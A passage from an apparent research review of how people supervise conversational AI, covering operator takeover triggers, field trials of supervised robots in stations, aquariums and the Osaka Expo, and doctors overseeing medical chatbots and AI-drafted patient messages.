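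The Alibaba workers' behavior also weakens the case against letting operators choose when to take over. They took over without a prompt, unlike nearly half of the pilot operators in the listening experiments. They knew the job, were responsible for finishing each chat, and wrote to customers all day, so joining a conversation was familiar to them. Their pay gave them little reason to take over, because they earned the same for a chat open to the AI whether the AI or a worker resolved it, and the quality bonus applied to their other chats.

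Newer customer-service software sometimes leaves the operator out of the decision. In the system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, fixed rules determine whether signals in the conversation lead to a handover. The rules use a running record of requests for clarification and for a human, so a single keyword doesn't trigger a handover. The record resets when the customer changes the subject. This should prevent needless transfers, but a customer who has clearly asked for a person may have to ask again.

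The Expo researchers also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the operator talked through one robot and called on a second, autonomous one for support. The operator could press one of three buttons to have the second robot ask the visitor for more details, suggest something different or back the operator up. For example, if a visitor complained that dogs need walking every day, the operator could press "back me up" and the second robot would praise walks as good exercise.

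The researchers propose that this arrangement supports the operator's sense of agency, but they have no ratings because privacy rules kept them from collecting data at the Expo. They observed one failure. Some visitors spoke directly to the second robot, which could speak only on the operator's command, so it stayed silent and the conversation stalled. Any arrangement that depends on one person pressing a button at the right time has this weakness, whether the button calls the human or the machine.

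### Where human operators did better

A good trigger would fire when a person is likely to do better than the AI. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on when that is. The researchers had a language model play a fire-service operator trying to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire reached them. Paid participants played the residents in a text chat. The researchers compared the results with spoken conversations from earlier studies, in which people had played the operator.

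| Resident | Persuaded by human operators | Persuaded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who wants to keep working | 20 of 26 (77%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Lindsay, who is babysitting two children | 12 of 12 (100%) | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| Niki, who is at home with her husband | 9 of 9 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Ross, whose van has broken down with elderly passengers | 27 of 29 (93%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
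| All four | 68 of 76 (89%) | 56 of 78 (72%) |

The totals understate the difference, because more than half of the language model's conversations were with Lindsay, who was fairly easy to persuade. If the model had met the four residents in the same proportions as the human operators did, its success rates would average 65 percent.

A human operator talking with Ross heard that the van was damaged, said at once that another was coming, told him where to meet it and later asked whether he could see it. In a failed conversation, the language model told Ross to evacuate. When he explained that the van had stopped and asked for a rescue vehicle, it told him to find a way out, then said that no vehicle was available, and kept urging him to leave with passengers who used walkers and wheelchairs. After 15 turns he was asking why he was wasting his time on the call.

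Zhang and colleagues report that the model failed to make and keep practical commitments and handled the unexpected poorly. The model persuaded 77 to 84 percent of residents who behaved as their role suggested, but only 47 to 60 percent of those who made new demands or departed from the script.

The first gap may have more to do with authority than with conversation. In the earlier studies, the human operators had a simulated ground vehicle they could send. The language model was told that it was an emergency operator and should be specific, but not that it had such a vehicle. A person who had to promise help without knowing whether any existed might also have become evasive. The earlier residents were also played by experimenters who chose from recorded lines, which left less room for surprises. In addition, the simulations on which the chat set-up was based used GPT-4o-mini, a small model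 from 2024. Zhang and colleagues write that an AI operator can persuade residents at a rate similar to a human's. Their best version reached 92 percent, but with simulated residents.

Nobody took over from the language model in these exchanges, so the conversations can only suggest when somebody should. Of the four triggers from the listening experiments, the one for replies without a feeling or a question would probably have caught the trouble with Ross, but only after the model had told him that no vehicle was available. His asking for the same thing twice, or for something only a person with authority could grant, would have been an earlier signal. The equivalent at the service desk is a customer who asks for an exception because she was in hospital and missed the refund deadline. A prompt at that point would reach the operator before the AI had refused her or promised too much.

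Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta (2026), in *Human perception in social tasks*, found that human operators of a robot did better than a language model when the task required awareness of the surroundings or reasoning about the context. People preferred the language model when they wanted quick access to broad information. But the model had no visual input, so its trouble with the surroundings may disappear once it can use a camera.

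### Whether users can tell who is speaking

A takeover might help users partly because they know a person has joined in, but they may not notice this on their own. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had 34 people ask a robot for information about a university building and decide whether to hand it a package. A person typed the robot's replies for half of the participants, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the other half. The robot used the same synthetic voice for both groups, and the researchers delayed the model's replies to imitate a person's typing speed. After each of four interactions, participants said who they thought was operating the robot.

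| Who operated the robot | Participants said "AI" | Participants said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53 of 68 | 15 of 68 |
| Person | 50 of 68 | 18 of 68 |

They were right 52 percent of the time, no better than chance. This is because they said "AI" about three times in four whether a person or an AI was operating the robot, as the table shows. They often cited slow replies as a reason for suspecting an AI, although people type slowly too. The human operators were also more formal than the model. Hriscu and colleagues suggest that people who follow guidelines strictly can sound like machines. Alibaba's workers follow decision trees with predefined responses, so customers may not realize that a person has taken over.

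Each participant dealt with only one kind of operator, which makes the task harder than noticing a change partway through. In the listening experiment, software altered the operator's voice to resemble the character's, but the difference was still obvious to users. Kawahara and colleagues want the switch to be seamless, and better voice conversion could hide the difference.

Users may not want the operator to be disguised. In Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta's *From automation to telepresence* (2025), people who learned that a person was operating the robot strongly preferred the operator's own voice, which they found more natural, more fluent and quicker to respond. If the higher empathy ratings in the listening experiment came from knowing that somebody was there, a firm that disguises its operators would lose that benefit while still paying for them. The customer would also be unable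 to tell whether the shop's promise of an exception came from an employee with the authority to make it or from the AI that had just got the refund period wrong.

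## Field trials of supervised conversational robots

A commuter who gets a poor answer from a robot can walk away, whereas laboratory volunteers usually stay until the researcher ends the conversation. *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, by Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, describes an early attempt, first reported in 2008, to supervise a robot in a public place. For six days, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall greeted passengers at the foot of a stairway in a Japanese railway station and offered directions to 38 nearby places.

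Pressure sensors in the floor showed the robot where people were standing, so it could approach them and point the right way. Its speech recogniser had got more than 90 percent of words right in the laboratory against similar background noise, but at the station the robot correctly understood 334 of 1,571 utterances, or 21 percent.

An operator was on call to do the listening. To test whether the robot could tell when it needed help, the operator ignored the conversations until a sphere on the screen turned red. The operator then listened to the visitor, chose the robot's next action from a menu, such as giving directions to the bus stop, and stayed in control until the visitor left. The robot called the operator when any of these things happened:

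- A motor was overloaded, or something pressed on a touch sensor for more than five seconds.
- The visitor said something like "That's not right" or "I don't understand".
- The robot had offered directions twice and heard no answer.
- It had gone through more than ten actions without giving directions.
- It had offered directions three or more times in a row.

The last three rules were necessary because most visitors who got a wrong answer left without complaining.

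The robot correctly directed 68.1 percent of 91 visitors to at least one place with the operator on call, compared with 29.9 percent of 77 visitors without the operator. Visitors also found the supervised robot more natural, easier to understand and better at understanding them.

Shiomi and colleagues counted an operator as needed if a visitor looked at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it had spoken, or asked for directions twice. This happened 85 times, and the robot called for help in 72 of these cases (84.7 percent). It called unnecessarily in only 23 of the 490 situations where nobody needed help. But only 32 of the 72 needed calls came within ten seconds, and in most of the remaining failures, the visitor left before the operator took over.

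The 84.7 percent figure also leaves out a serious kind of mistake. If the recogniser mistook one place name for another, the robot confidently gave directions to the wrong place without calling anyone. The AI speaker that promises ninety days for a refund makes the same kind of mistake.

### How many robots one person can look after

In Shiomi and colleagues' trial, the operator controlled the robot 57 percent of the time during conversations but only 25 percent of the time overall, because the robot had nobody to talk to for more than half of the trial. The fan-out formula therefore gives very different answers for a quiet station and a busy one. The 25 percent figure suggests that the operator had time for three more robots, but a busier station would leave time for fewer.

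| | Time without the operator | Time under the operator's control | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station as it was, including idle time | 34,373 seconds | 11,527 seconds | 4.0 |
| Station with a visitor always waiting | 8,551 seconds | 11,527 seconds | 1.7 |

Shiomi and colleagues hoped that a few operators would one day control hundreds of robots, but one operator could not have kept up with two robots like this one during rush hour.

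In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), one operator controlled four robots that talked and moved around a shopping arcade. A robot that needed help finding its way could wait for the operator, as a driverless car can, but one that needed help during a conversation could not.

In *How many social robots can one operator control?*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011) estimated fan-out before installing the robots by modelling the conversations and the operator's activity. They also simulated how well the team would perform, then tested the approach in a shopping mall. They proposed customer satisfaction as an important measure of the team's performance. This measure matters because the basic formula gives the same result whether the operator arrives after two seconds or twenty. In *Designing and Implementing a Human–Robot Team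 for Social Interactions*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013) added a model of the timing of operations and built a simulation tool. Such an estimate applies to a particular task and place, as the station figures show.

### Selling souvenirs in two booths

A robot can reduce the time pressure by keeping the visitor occupied until the operator is ready. Sakai, Kawata and colleagues tested this for 13 days in 2021 at Nifrel, a combined aquarium and zoo in Osaka (*Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, 2024). Two booths near the exit each had two small robots, which asked visitors which animals they had liked and then recommended a souvenir. One operator looked after both booths.

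The software suggested three souvenirs, and the operator picked one and pressed a button to join. The robots then talked to each other briefly. One might say it was glad the visitor liked white tigers and ask the other to suggest something suitable. From this exchange, the operator learned what the conversation had been about and had an obvious first line. The operator spoke through one robot and could press buttons to make the other ask a useful question, such as how much the souvenir cost.

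Conversations lasted six minutes on average. The operator was involved for 81 seconds of a supervised conversation and talked for 45. The busiest hour had 17 conversations, so an operator who joined them all would have been involved for only 23 minutes. Yet when both booths were occupied and the operator had finished in one, they started a recommendation in the other only 148 times out of 194. In the remaining cases, the system had a fault such as a poor network connection, or the operator couldn't start in time. The fan-out formula doesn't account for visitors needing the operator at the same time.

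The shortest gap between two recommendations was nine seconds, which Sakai and colleagues suspect was too short for the operator to understand what the next visitor had said. They didn't measure the operators' fatigue or how easy the system was to use, so the trial shows how much time the work took but not how demanding it was.

Museum visitors who heard the operator's recommendation wanted to buy the souvenir more than those who heard the robots' own, but they were no more satisfied and didn't think the robots had understood them better. Sakai and colleagues also asked how likely visitors were to recommend the robots to a friend, on a scale from 0 to 10. With an operator, fewer visitors gave scores of 6 or below and more gave a 7 or 8. In the listening experiment with takeover prompts, the operator also seems mainly to have prevented very low ratings.

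The operator may not be the only reason supervised conversations were rated higher. Visitors answered questions for about 203 seconds before getting a recommendation in the autonomous version, compared with 104 seconds in the supervised one, and some may have rated the robots lower because of the longer questioning. The system also switched a conversation to the autonomous version if the operator couldn't manage it. The ratings for supervised conversations therefore come only from visitors the operator reached, who were 286 of the 366 visitors on supervised days.

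### Catching up with six conversations

In a later trial at Nifrel, operators received written summaries instead of a conversation between robots. Yamashita, Mochizuki and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *複数人同時対話における引継ぎのための抽象型の対話形式の対話要約の実証*, a Japanese conference paper published without peer review. For 28 days in 2024, robots running on GPT-4o told visitors about the animals and the building. One operator at a time watched four robots on half the days and six on the other half. The operator took over if a robot couldn't answer, misheard or gave wrong information, if the conversation stalled, or if a visitor used a gesture or held something up.

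The operator's screen showed each conversation as a full transcript, a prose summary, or a summary written as a shorter dialogue. After each of the 654 takeovers, the operator rated from 1 to 5 how useful the text had been and how frustrating it was to catch up.

| | Four robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful format | Prose summary | Short dialogue |
| Least useful format | Short dialogue | Prose summary |
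| Frustration | No significant differences | Lowest with the short dialogue, highest with the prose summary |

Yamashita and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much time operators had to listen to the conversations. With four robots, operators often enlarged the video of one conversation and listened, so a sentence naming the topic was enough. With six, they relied more on the text, and the short dialogue showed who had said what and in what tone. Each operator worked three to nine days and used only one format a day, so differences between operators or days may have affected the ratings.

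A summary cannot recover what the speech recogniser missed. In one example from the trial, the recogniser turned the Japanese name for a clownfish into "hidden bear's path". GPT-4o worked out what the visitor meant and said where to find the fish. The visitor then appeared to ask about kimonos, and the robot sent them to a member of staff. The Japanese word for "living things" ends in the same sounds as "kimono", so the visitor was probably asking about the animals. Both summaries repeated "kimono", so an operator who relied on them could have made the same mistake.

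Operators took over 315 times when they had four robots to watch and 339 times when they had six, so daily takeovers per robot fell from 5.6 to 4.0. The extra robots may have stood in quieter places, or the operators may have missed more of the conversations that needed them. To tell which, someone would have to review the recordings and count the conversations in which an operator should have stepped in.

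### Who should talk and who should drive

When each operator has one robot, the question is which part of the work to automate. *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki et al., 2025) compared two answers in 277 short tours at Nifrel. A small wheeled robot called Teleco led each visitor to two tanks and introduced three species of pufferfish.

In 212 tours, the operator did everything, including the talking, and software changed their voice to match the robot's. In the other 65, GPT-4o did the talking, helped by a camera on the visitor's head and a second model that described its images. The operator still steered the robot through the crowd and controlled its gestures and facial expressions. They also monitored what GPT-4o said and could pause it to correct a mistake. Nobody told the visitors about the operator in either version.

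Visitors rated the operator's tours 6.0 out of 7 on average and GPT-4o's tours 5.4. The table shows six of the eleven statements they rated.

| Statement | Operator talks | GPT-4o talks | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was satisfied with the conversation | 5.9 | 5.5 | Yes |
| I actively participated | 5.3 | 5.2 | No |
| My interest in the animals deepened | 6.0 | 5.8 | No |
| The robot was looking at the same things as me | 6.1 | 5.4 | Yes |
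| The robot's speech suited the situation | 6.1 | 5.3 | Yes |
| The robot's actions suited the situation | 6.0 | 5.3 | Yes |

The operators were better at leading people around. They often said things like "Follow me" and "Please come here", and they expressed more empathy, which Guo and colleagues identify as the main difference between the two versions. GPT-4o invited questions more often, but visitors didn't report participating more. Its tours interested them about as much as the operators' did. GPT-4o also spoke for almost twice as long at a time, 8.8 seconds on average compared with 4.5.

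The last row of the table is surprising, because a person controlled the robot's actions in both versions. Visitors who disliked the conversation may have rated everything lower, but dividing the work may also have made the operator's part harder. An operator who is talking can say "Come over here" while turning the robot towards the next tank, but one who only drives has to guess when GPT-4o will finish its sentence, and GPT-4o can't tell the visitor where the robot is about to go. The experiment with automatic gestures divided the work the other way. The operator talked and software moved the robot part of the time, and operators' sense of control fell.

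Guo and colleagues ran GPT-4o's tours only when the aquarium was quiet, because the speech recogniser couldn't handle noise. The quiet should have helped GPT-4o, although visitors at those times may also have differed from visitors at busier times. Automating the talking didn't reduce the number of staff needed, since each robot still needed a driver. Operators filled in a questionnaire after each tour about the guidance and how usable the controls were. Guo and colleagues left the answers for a later analysis, so the paper can't show whether operators would rather talk or drive.

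### A second robot that the operator can only ask

*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* describes a system used at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, in which two Teleco robots drove up to a visitor autonomously and positioned themselves to form a triangle with the visitor. The operator talked through one robot and used the three support buttons to call on the other, whose lines GPT-4.1 generated. For safety reasons, the operator could turn the first robot and change its height but not drive it forward.

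The designers give two reasons why this should support the operator's sense of agency. One is that the operator hears the visitor as if standing in the robot's place. Microphones on the robot's head pick up sound from four directions, and software tracks the visitor and selects the direction to listen to. If the visitor is on the robot's left, the operator hears them in the left side of the headphones, and the voice shifts when the operator turns the robot. This fits the comparator model, because the operator can predict how the sound will change when they turn the robot. However, it would support a feeling of controlling the robot's body more than of controlling the conversation.

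The other reason is shared agency, in which the operator asks the second robot for help but leaves the words and timing to it. The designers argue that holding a conversation while fully controlling two speakers would be very difficult.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it hasn't been formally evaluated. About 7,300 people entered the pavilion over six days, but the team didn't count how many talked with the Telecos. Several people who acted as operators said they could hear the visitor clearly despite the noise. This suggests the sound system worked, but it doesn't support the claim about agency.

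The souvenir booths suggest a way to test it. Operators there also pressed a button to make a second robot speak, but each button produced a prepared line, so they knew what the robot would say. At the Expo, the operator had to wait for GPT-4.1 to write the line and could not approve it first. Researchers could give operators the same three buttons with either prepared or generated lines, then ask how far they had decided what the second robot said. A third group, whose assistant joined in without being asked, would show whether pressing the button affects operators' answers.

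The "back me up" button also needs testing for safety. An operator who wrongly remembers the refund period as ninety days could press it and have a second robot agree, so the customer would hear the mistake from two speakers.

### Less work, or just a chair?

Serving customers through a robot can feel easier than serving them in person, even without any AI. In *Local vs. Avatar Robot*, Baba, Song and colleagues (2021) hired ten people to promote a website at lunchtime in a Tokyo office building. Customers scanned a code with their phones to open the site, which showed which of the building's restaurants had free tables. Each worker spent an hour promoting it in person and an hour promoting it through a small robot, speaking every word from a room on another floor. The workers then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with scores from 0 to 100.

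| Demand | Through the robot | In person | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 17.5 | 53.7 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 31.1 | 48.6 | Yes |
| Frustration | 40.2 | 54.2 | No (p = 0.086) |
| Effort | 64.7 | 75.5 | No |
| Mental | 70.0 | 61.9 | No |
| Overall, weighted by importance to the worker | 53.3 | 60.6 | Yes |

The robot reduced physical demand because the workers could sit down. Several also said that being ignored hurt less on a screen. Workers with more customer service experience found working through the robot less demanding (r = −0.76), although the correlation is imprecise with only ten people.

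The robot stopped about 95 of every 1,000 people who passed, compared with 32 for the same workers in person. But only 8 per 1,000 scanned the code at the robot, compared with 14 in person. Baba and colleagues found no significant difference in scans, but workers averaged fewer than two each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Many customers who stopped at the robot without scanning the code hardly understood what it was for.

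If the supervisor of an AI speaker reports a lower workload than ordinary shop staff, part of the reason may be that the supervisor is sitting in another room. When the workers spoke through the robot, they rated mental demand highest, even with only one robot to look after. They said it was hard to read customers' faces on the screen while thinking of what to say. With an AI speaker, they wouldn't have to think of what to say, but a supervisor with six robots would have six screens to read, and some of the time pressure would probably return.

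### What visitors wanted and what operators felt

In several of these trials, people came for the robot more than for the service. At the station, visitors asked the way to vending machines they could see a few metres away, and some stayed to test the robot after they had their directions. Sakai and colleagues think satisfaction was similar with and without an operator because people enjoyed talking to a robot and having their picture taken. Such visitors are poor judges of supervision. A passenger about to miss a train would care more about a wrong answer and might give up sooner.

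Operators clearly improved the service when the AI was weak at conversation. The largest gain was at the station, where the robot misunderstood four utterances in five. The gain was smaller in the aquarium tours with GPT-4o, but the trials used different tasks and measures, so this isn't good evidence of a trend. Current models would probably need less help finding something to say, but they would still need help if the microphone picked up the wrong words.

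The researchers learned much less about the operators.

| Trial | What researchers recorded about operators |
|---|---|
| Train station | Time in control |
| Souvenir booths | Time talking, conversations reached, use of buttons |
| Four or six robots | Usefulness of the text and frustration with it, after each takeover |
| Aquarium tours | Questionnaire on the guidance and the controls, not analysed |
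| World Expo | Informal remarks about the sound |
| Office building | Workload and comments |

None of these results measures the sense of control, and the time an operator spends in control doesn't show how much control they feel. The operator at the station was in control for more than half of the conversation time, but only after a call from the robot, and mostly to supply words it had failed to hear. That operator may have felt in charge of the robot or only that they were helping it hear.

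One reason for the gap is that a field trial can have hundreds of visitors but only a handful of operators. Sakai and colleagues had two, and Yamashita and colleagues had four. That is too few to show how operators in general would feel, but each operator can answer a short question many times. Yamashita and colleagues already had their operators answer three rating questions after every takeover. A fourth, on how much they had decided what the visitor heard, would have produced 654 answers in ordinary working conditions. The operators would also need to answer it after some conversations they only watched, so that the ratings covered that part of the job.

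## Studies of professionals who supervise AI conversations

A doctor who lets a chatbot overlook a symptom has more to answer for than an operator who lets an aquarium robot name the wrong fish, and may have to explain the mistake to the patient, an employer or a court. Researchers have tried several ways for doctors to supervise chatbots. These differ mainly in how much the patient can read before the doctor has checked it.

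| Arrangement | When the doctor reads the AI's words | What the patient may already have read |
|---|---|---|
| Live watching | At the same moment as the patient | Everything so far |
| Rating each message | Up to 15 minutes after the patient | Possibly the whole conversation |
| Review before advice | After the AI has interviewed the patient | The AI's questions, but no diagnosis or treatment plan |
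| Approval of drafts | Before the patient | Nothing |

### A doctor watching every chat

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested live monitoring of AI conversations with patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment chatted by text before the visit with AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor.

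One of seven trained doctors watched each chat through the patient's shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to interrupt in any of these cases:

- Somebody seemed at immediate risk of harm.
- The AI had caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but three times they spoke to the patient about the chat, either during it or at the end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Because two of these remarks concerned emergencies, counting only stopped chats understates the doctors' contribution to safety.

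With only 100 chats, the true rate of necessary stops could be as high as 3 percent. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so if all those patients had used AMIE, up to about 43 chats might have needed stopping. The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care, and the rate could also be higher among them. Two people were found to belong to one of these groups during the chat, when they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for their appointment. Brodeur and colleagues removed them from the study and did not count their chats as safety stops.

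Few interventions can also mean that supervisors missed mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues' study provides a partial check, because three doctors who had not supervised a given chat later read its transcript. They criticized a few chats for gaps in the patient's medical, family or medication history but rated nearly all of them favourably. This makes it less likely that the supervisors overlooked something serious, although the reviewers were grading the quality of the conversation rather than judging whether somebody should have stopped it.

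Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews. They said that once they had helped patients log in and share their screens, the chats were largely self-sustaining and they mostly observed. They worried that AMIE might misjudge urgent cases or reinforce patients' anxiety about their health, and that doctors might rely on it too much. The interviewers asked about safety, technical barriers and the burden of supervision, so the answers don't show how much control the supervisors felt they had.

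This is passive monitoring under ideal conditions. Each supervisor had a single conversation, knew the subject, had written rules for stepping in and could talk to the patient immediately afterwards to correct any errors. The monitoring saved no time, because the patient then saw another doctor. That doctor was not a dependable second check, since in 16 of 60 survey responses the doctor had not had a chance to read the chat or its summary.

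Supervision relied on screen sharing, which required a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7 percent of the patients who enrolled dropped out because of problems with their devices. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give unsafe answers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

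### Fifteen minutes to check a message

*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser arrangement at Alan, a French health insurer whose members can ask doctors questions in an app. Alan let patients choose to talk to an AI called Mo instead of waiting for a doctor. Mo's messages went straight to the patient. A doctor then had 15 minutes to give each message one of four ratings, the lowest of which hid it from the patient.

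A doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation, and Mo never resumed it. Doctors could also stop Mo at any time, even while it was writing a reply. After every conversation, the doctor read the whole exchange and contacted the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

In three weeks, Mo sent 1,265 messages. The doctors hid three and rated another 45 as poor but left those visible. They judged none of the 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

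The 15-minute limit is long compared with the conversations. Mo sent about four messages to each patient. Patients typically waited 0.2 minutes for a reply and took 1.1 minutes to send their next message, so four exchanges would take roughly five minutes. A patient could finish talking with Mo before the doctor had to read its first message. Some doctors probably read the messages sooner, and the compulsory contact afterwards gave them a chance to correct mistakes. But by then a patient might already have acted on wrong advice, for example by taking a second tablet that Mo had said was safe.

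The safety figures also come from the supervising doctors, who wouldn't hide a message or rate it low for an error they hadn't noticed. If Alan's doctors noticed only one serious error in three, for example, the three hidden messages would imply about nine serious errors in total. The real proportion is unknown because Lizée and colleagues report no separate review by doctors who hadn't supervised the conversation.

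Patients offered Mo rated their conversations slightly higher than those who were not, at 4.58 compared with 4.42 out of 5. Only 20 percent of patients gave a rating, and those in the Mo group had also heard from a doctor at the end. Alan's technology company paid for the study, and five of its six authors were employees with stock options.

### Advice only after a doctor's review

A hospital can keep patients from reading unchecked advice by preventing the AI from giving any. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that interviewed each patient but was not allowed to offer a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or change of habits for that patient. A second program checked every reply before it went out and had up to three attempts to remove any such advice.

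After the interview, the AI wrote a note for the supervising doctor and a draft message to the patient. The note covered what the patient had reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. The doctor's screen showed the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

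This arrangement separates the functions of a conversation more sharply than most do. The AI gathers information and proposes an analysis, but the doctor makes the decision before the patient hears it. The doctor can decide hours later, so the patient never has to wait in the middle of a chat for a busy supervisor.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. In each case, the AI, a doctor with little experience of independent practice, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient, and none was allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview. Another 19 doctors judged the results.

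| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Supervisor rated the experience fair or better | 80% | 75% | 65% |

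The AI did well, but the comparison is unfair to the people it was compared with. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis while they take a history, and they normally tell the patient what they think. In this study they had to withhold their diagnosis while working by text chat, without special training. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well these professions do their usual work.

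Surprisingly, the supervisors' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 cases and improved them in 4. The judges approved the supervisor's final decision in only half the cases. In 43.3 percent, they thought the supervisor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 percent, they thought there was too little information to send a message.

One explanation is that the AI's diagnoses were already good, so there was more room to make them worse than better. Human-AI combinations in general have shown the same pattern when the AI is better than the human. Vedadi and colleagues also note that many edits had other aims, such as shortening the note, adding advice about when to seek urgent care, or meeting the needs of whoever handles billing. Judges who score the list of diagnoses give no credit for these edits. The supervisors had received general instructions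 but no training in the task, and sometimes they and the judges simply disagreed.

The review did catch some errors. In one case, the AI left pain in the upper right of the abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues concluded from the edits that supervisors consistently corrected invented or missing details, which were about as common in notes written by people. A supervisor who looks only at the diagnosis could easily approve such a note, because the diagnosis follows from the symptoms it lists. Finding the error requires checking the transcript, which takes time.

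Reviewing a case took about 60 percent of the time that doctors had needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier study. This is a modest gain, and text consultations may be slower than ordinary ones. Supervisors found the work demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long.

In interviews, several supervisors also said they wanted more options than sending a message or ordering a follow-up, such as contacting the patient or sending them for more urgent care. Supervisors could veto any of the advice but had few ways to check whether they should. For example, a supervisor with one question about a patient's chest pain could not ask the patient directly. Alphabet funded this study too, and all the authors were its employees.

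### Approving faulty drafts

Doctors who approve AI drafts see every word before the patient does, so this arrangement seems to give them the most control. To test whether doctors use that control, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, showed primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

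According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which together with the average implies that about 20 took part. Doctors sent some of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

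Unlike someone pressing a fake Approve button, these doctors could change any sentence or discard the draft, and the patient would have received whatever they wrote. Approval therefore gave them control only over the errors they noticed. If 20 drafts in 1,000 were faulty and doctors performed as they did here, about 13 faulty messages would still reach patients.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements. The promise of ninety days for a refund is visible on the operator's screen, and an operator who knows the rule may notice the mistake. A reply that only suggests rest when it should have told the patient to come in today contains nothing false. To see what is missing, the doctor has to work out an answer before or while reading the draft, which is the effort the draft was meant to save. Epocrates reports that such drafts can ease doctors' mental burden, but some of that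 relief may come from no longer working out the answer independently.

The result undermines the idea that a doctor's approval means a message is free of errors. It doesn't prove that drafts make messages more dangerous, because doctors who write every reply themselves also make mistakes. The study had about 20 participants, so the exact share of missed errors is uncertain. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but doctors who consider the drafts safe may not think the warning applies to them.

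Vedadi and colleagues' supervisors seem to have caught invented details much more reliably than doctors answering patients' messages. This may be because the supervisors' only job was to review a case, and they had the transcript next to the note, while a doctor answering messages may have to search the medical record to check a single sentence. The difference could also come from how the two groups of researchers counted errors, since Vedadi and colleagues don't report how many each supervisor missed.

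### What checking costs

Doctors in ordinary practice use few AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 through the logs of their record software. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts. Better instructions to the AI raised the share from 12 to 20 percent. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that staff never answered, which gave staff more to read even when they sent no reply.

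Low use may mean that staff were exercising control by rejecting most drafts. It may also mean that they found the drafts useless or never opened them. In either case, the usage rate doesn't indicate how carefully they checked the fifth of the drafts they used.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives one reason for rejecting drafts: doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. The researchers reached this conclusion by developing a tool to compare AI-written replies with doctors' real ones and analysing 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Sarah Preum, one of the study's leaders, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

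An invented example shows why time saved and errors caught pull in opposite directions. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to write a reply, one minute to skim a draft, and three more to rewrite a bad one. The average time with drafts is

1 + 3 × share of drafts rewritten

Using drafts takes less than three minutes a message as long as the doctor rewrites fewer than two thirds of them. If checking takes two and a half minutes because the doctor opens the patient's record each time, drafts save time only when fewer than one in six needs rewriting, and even a perfect draft saves just 30 seconds. An employer who introduces drafts to save two minutes a message is in effect counting on doctors to skim them.

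In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, several doctors who used AI to write up consultations said that the notes might contain errors and needed so much checking that the tool saved them little time.

### Suggested replies in contact centres

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examines 5,179 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

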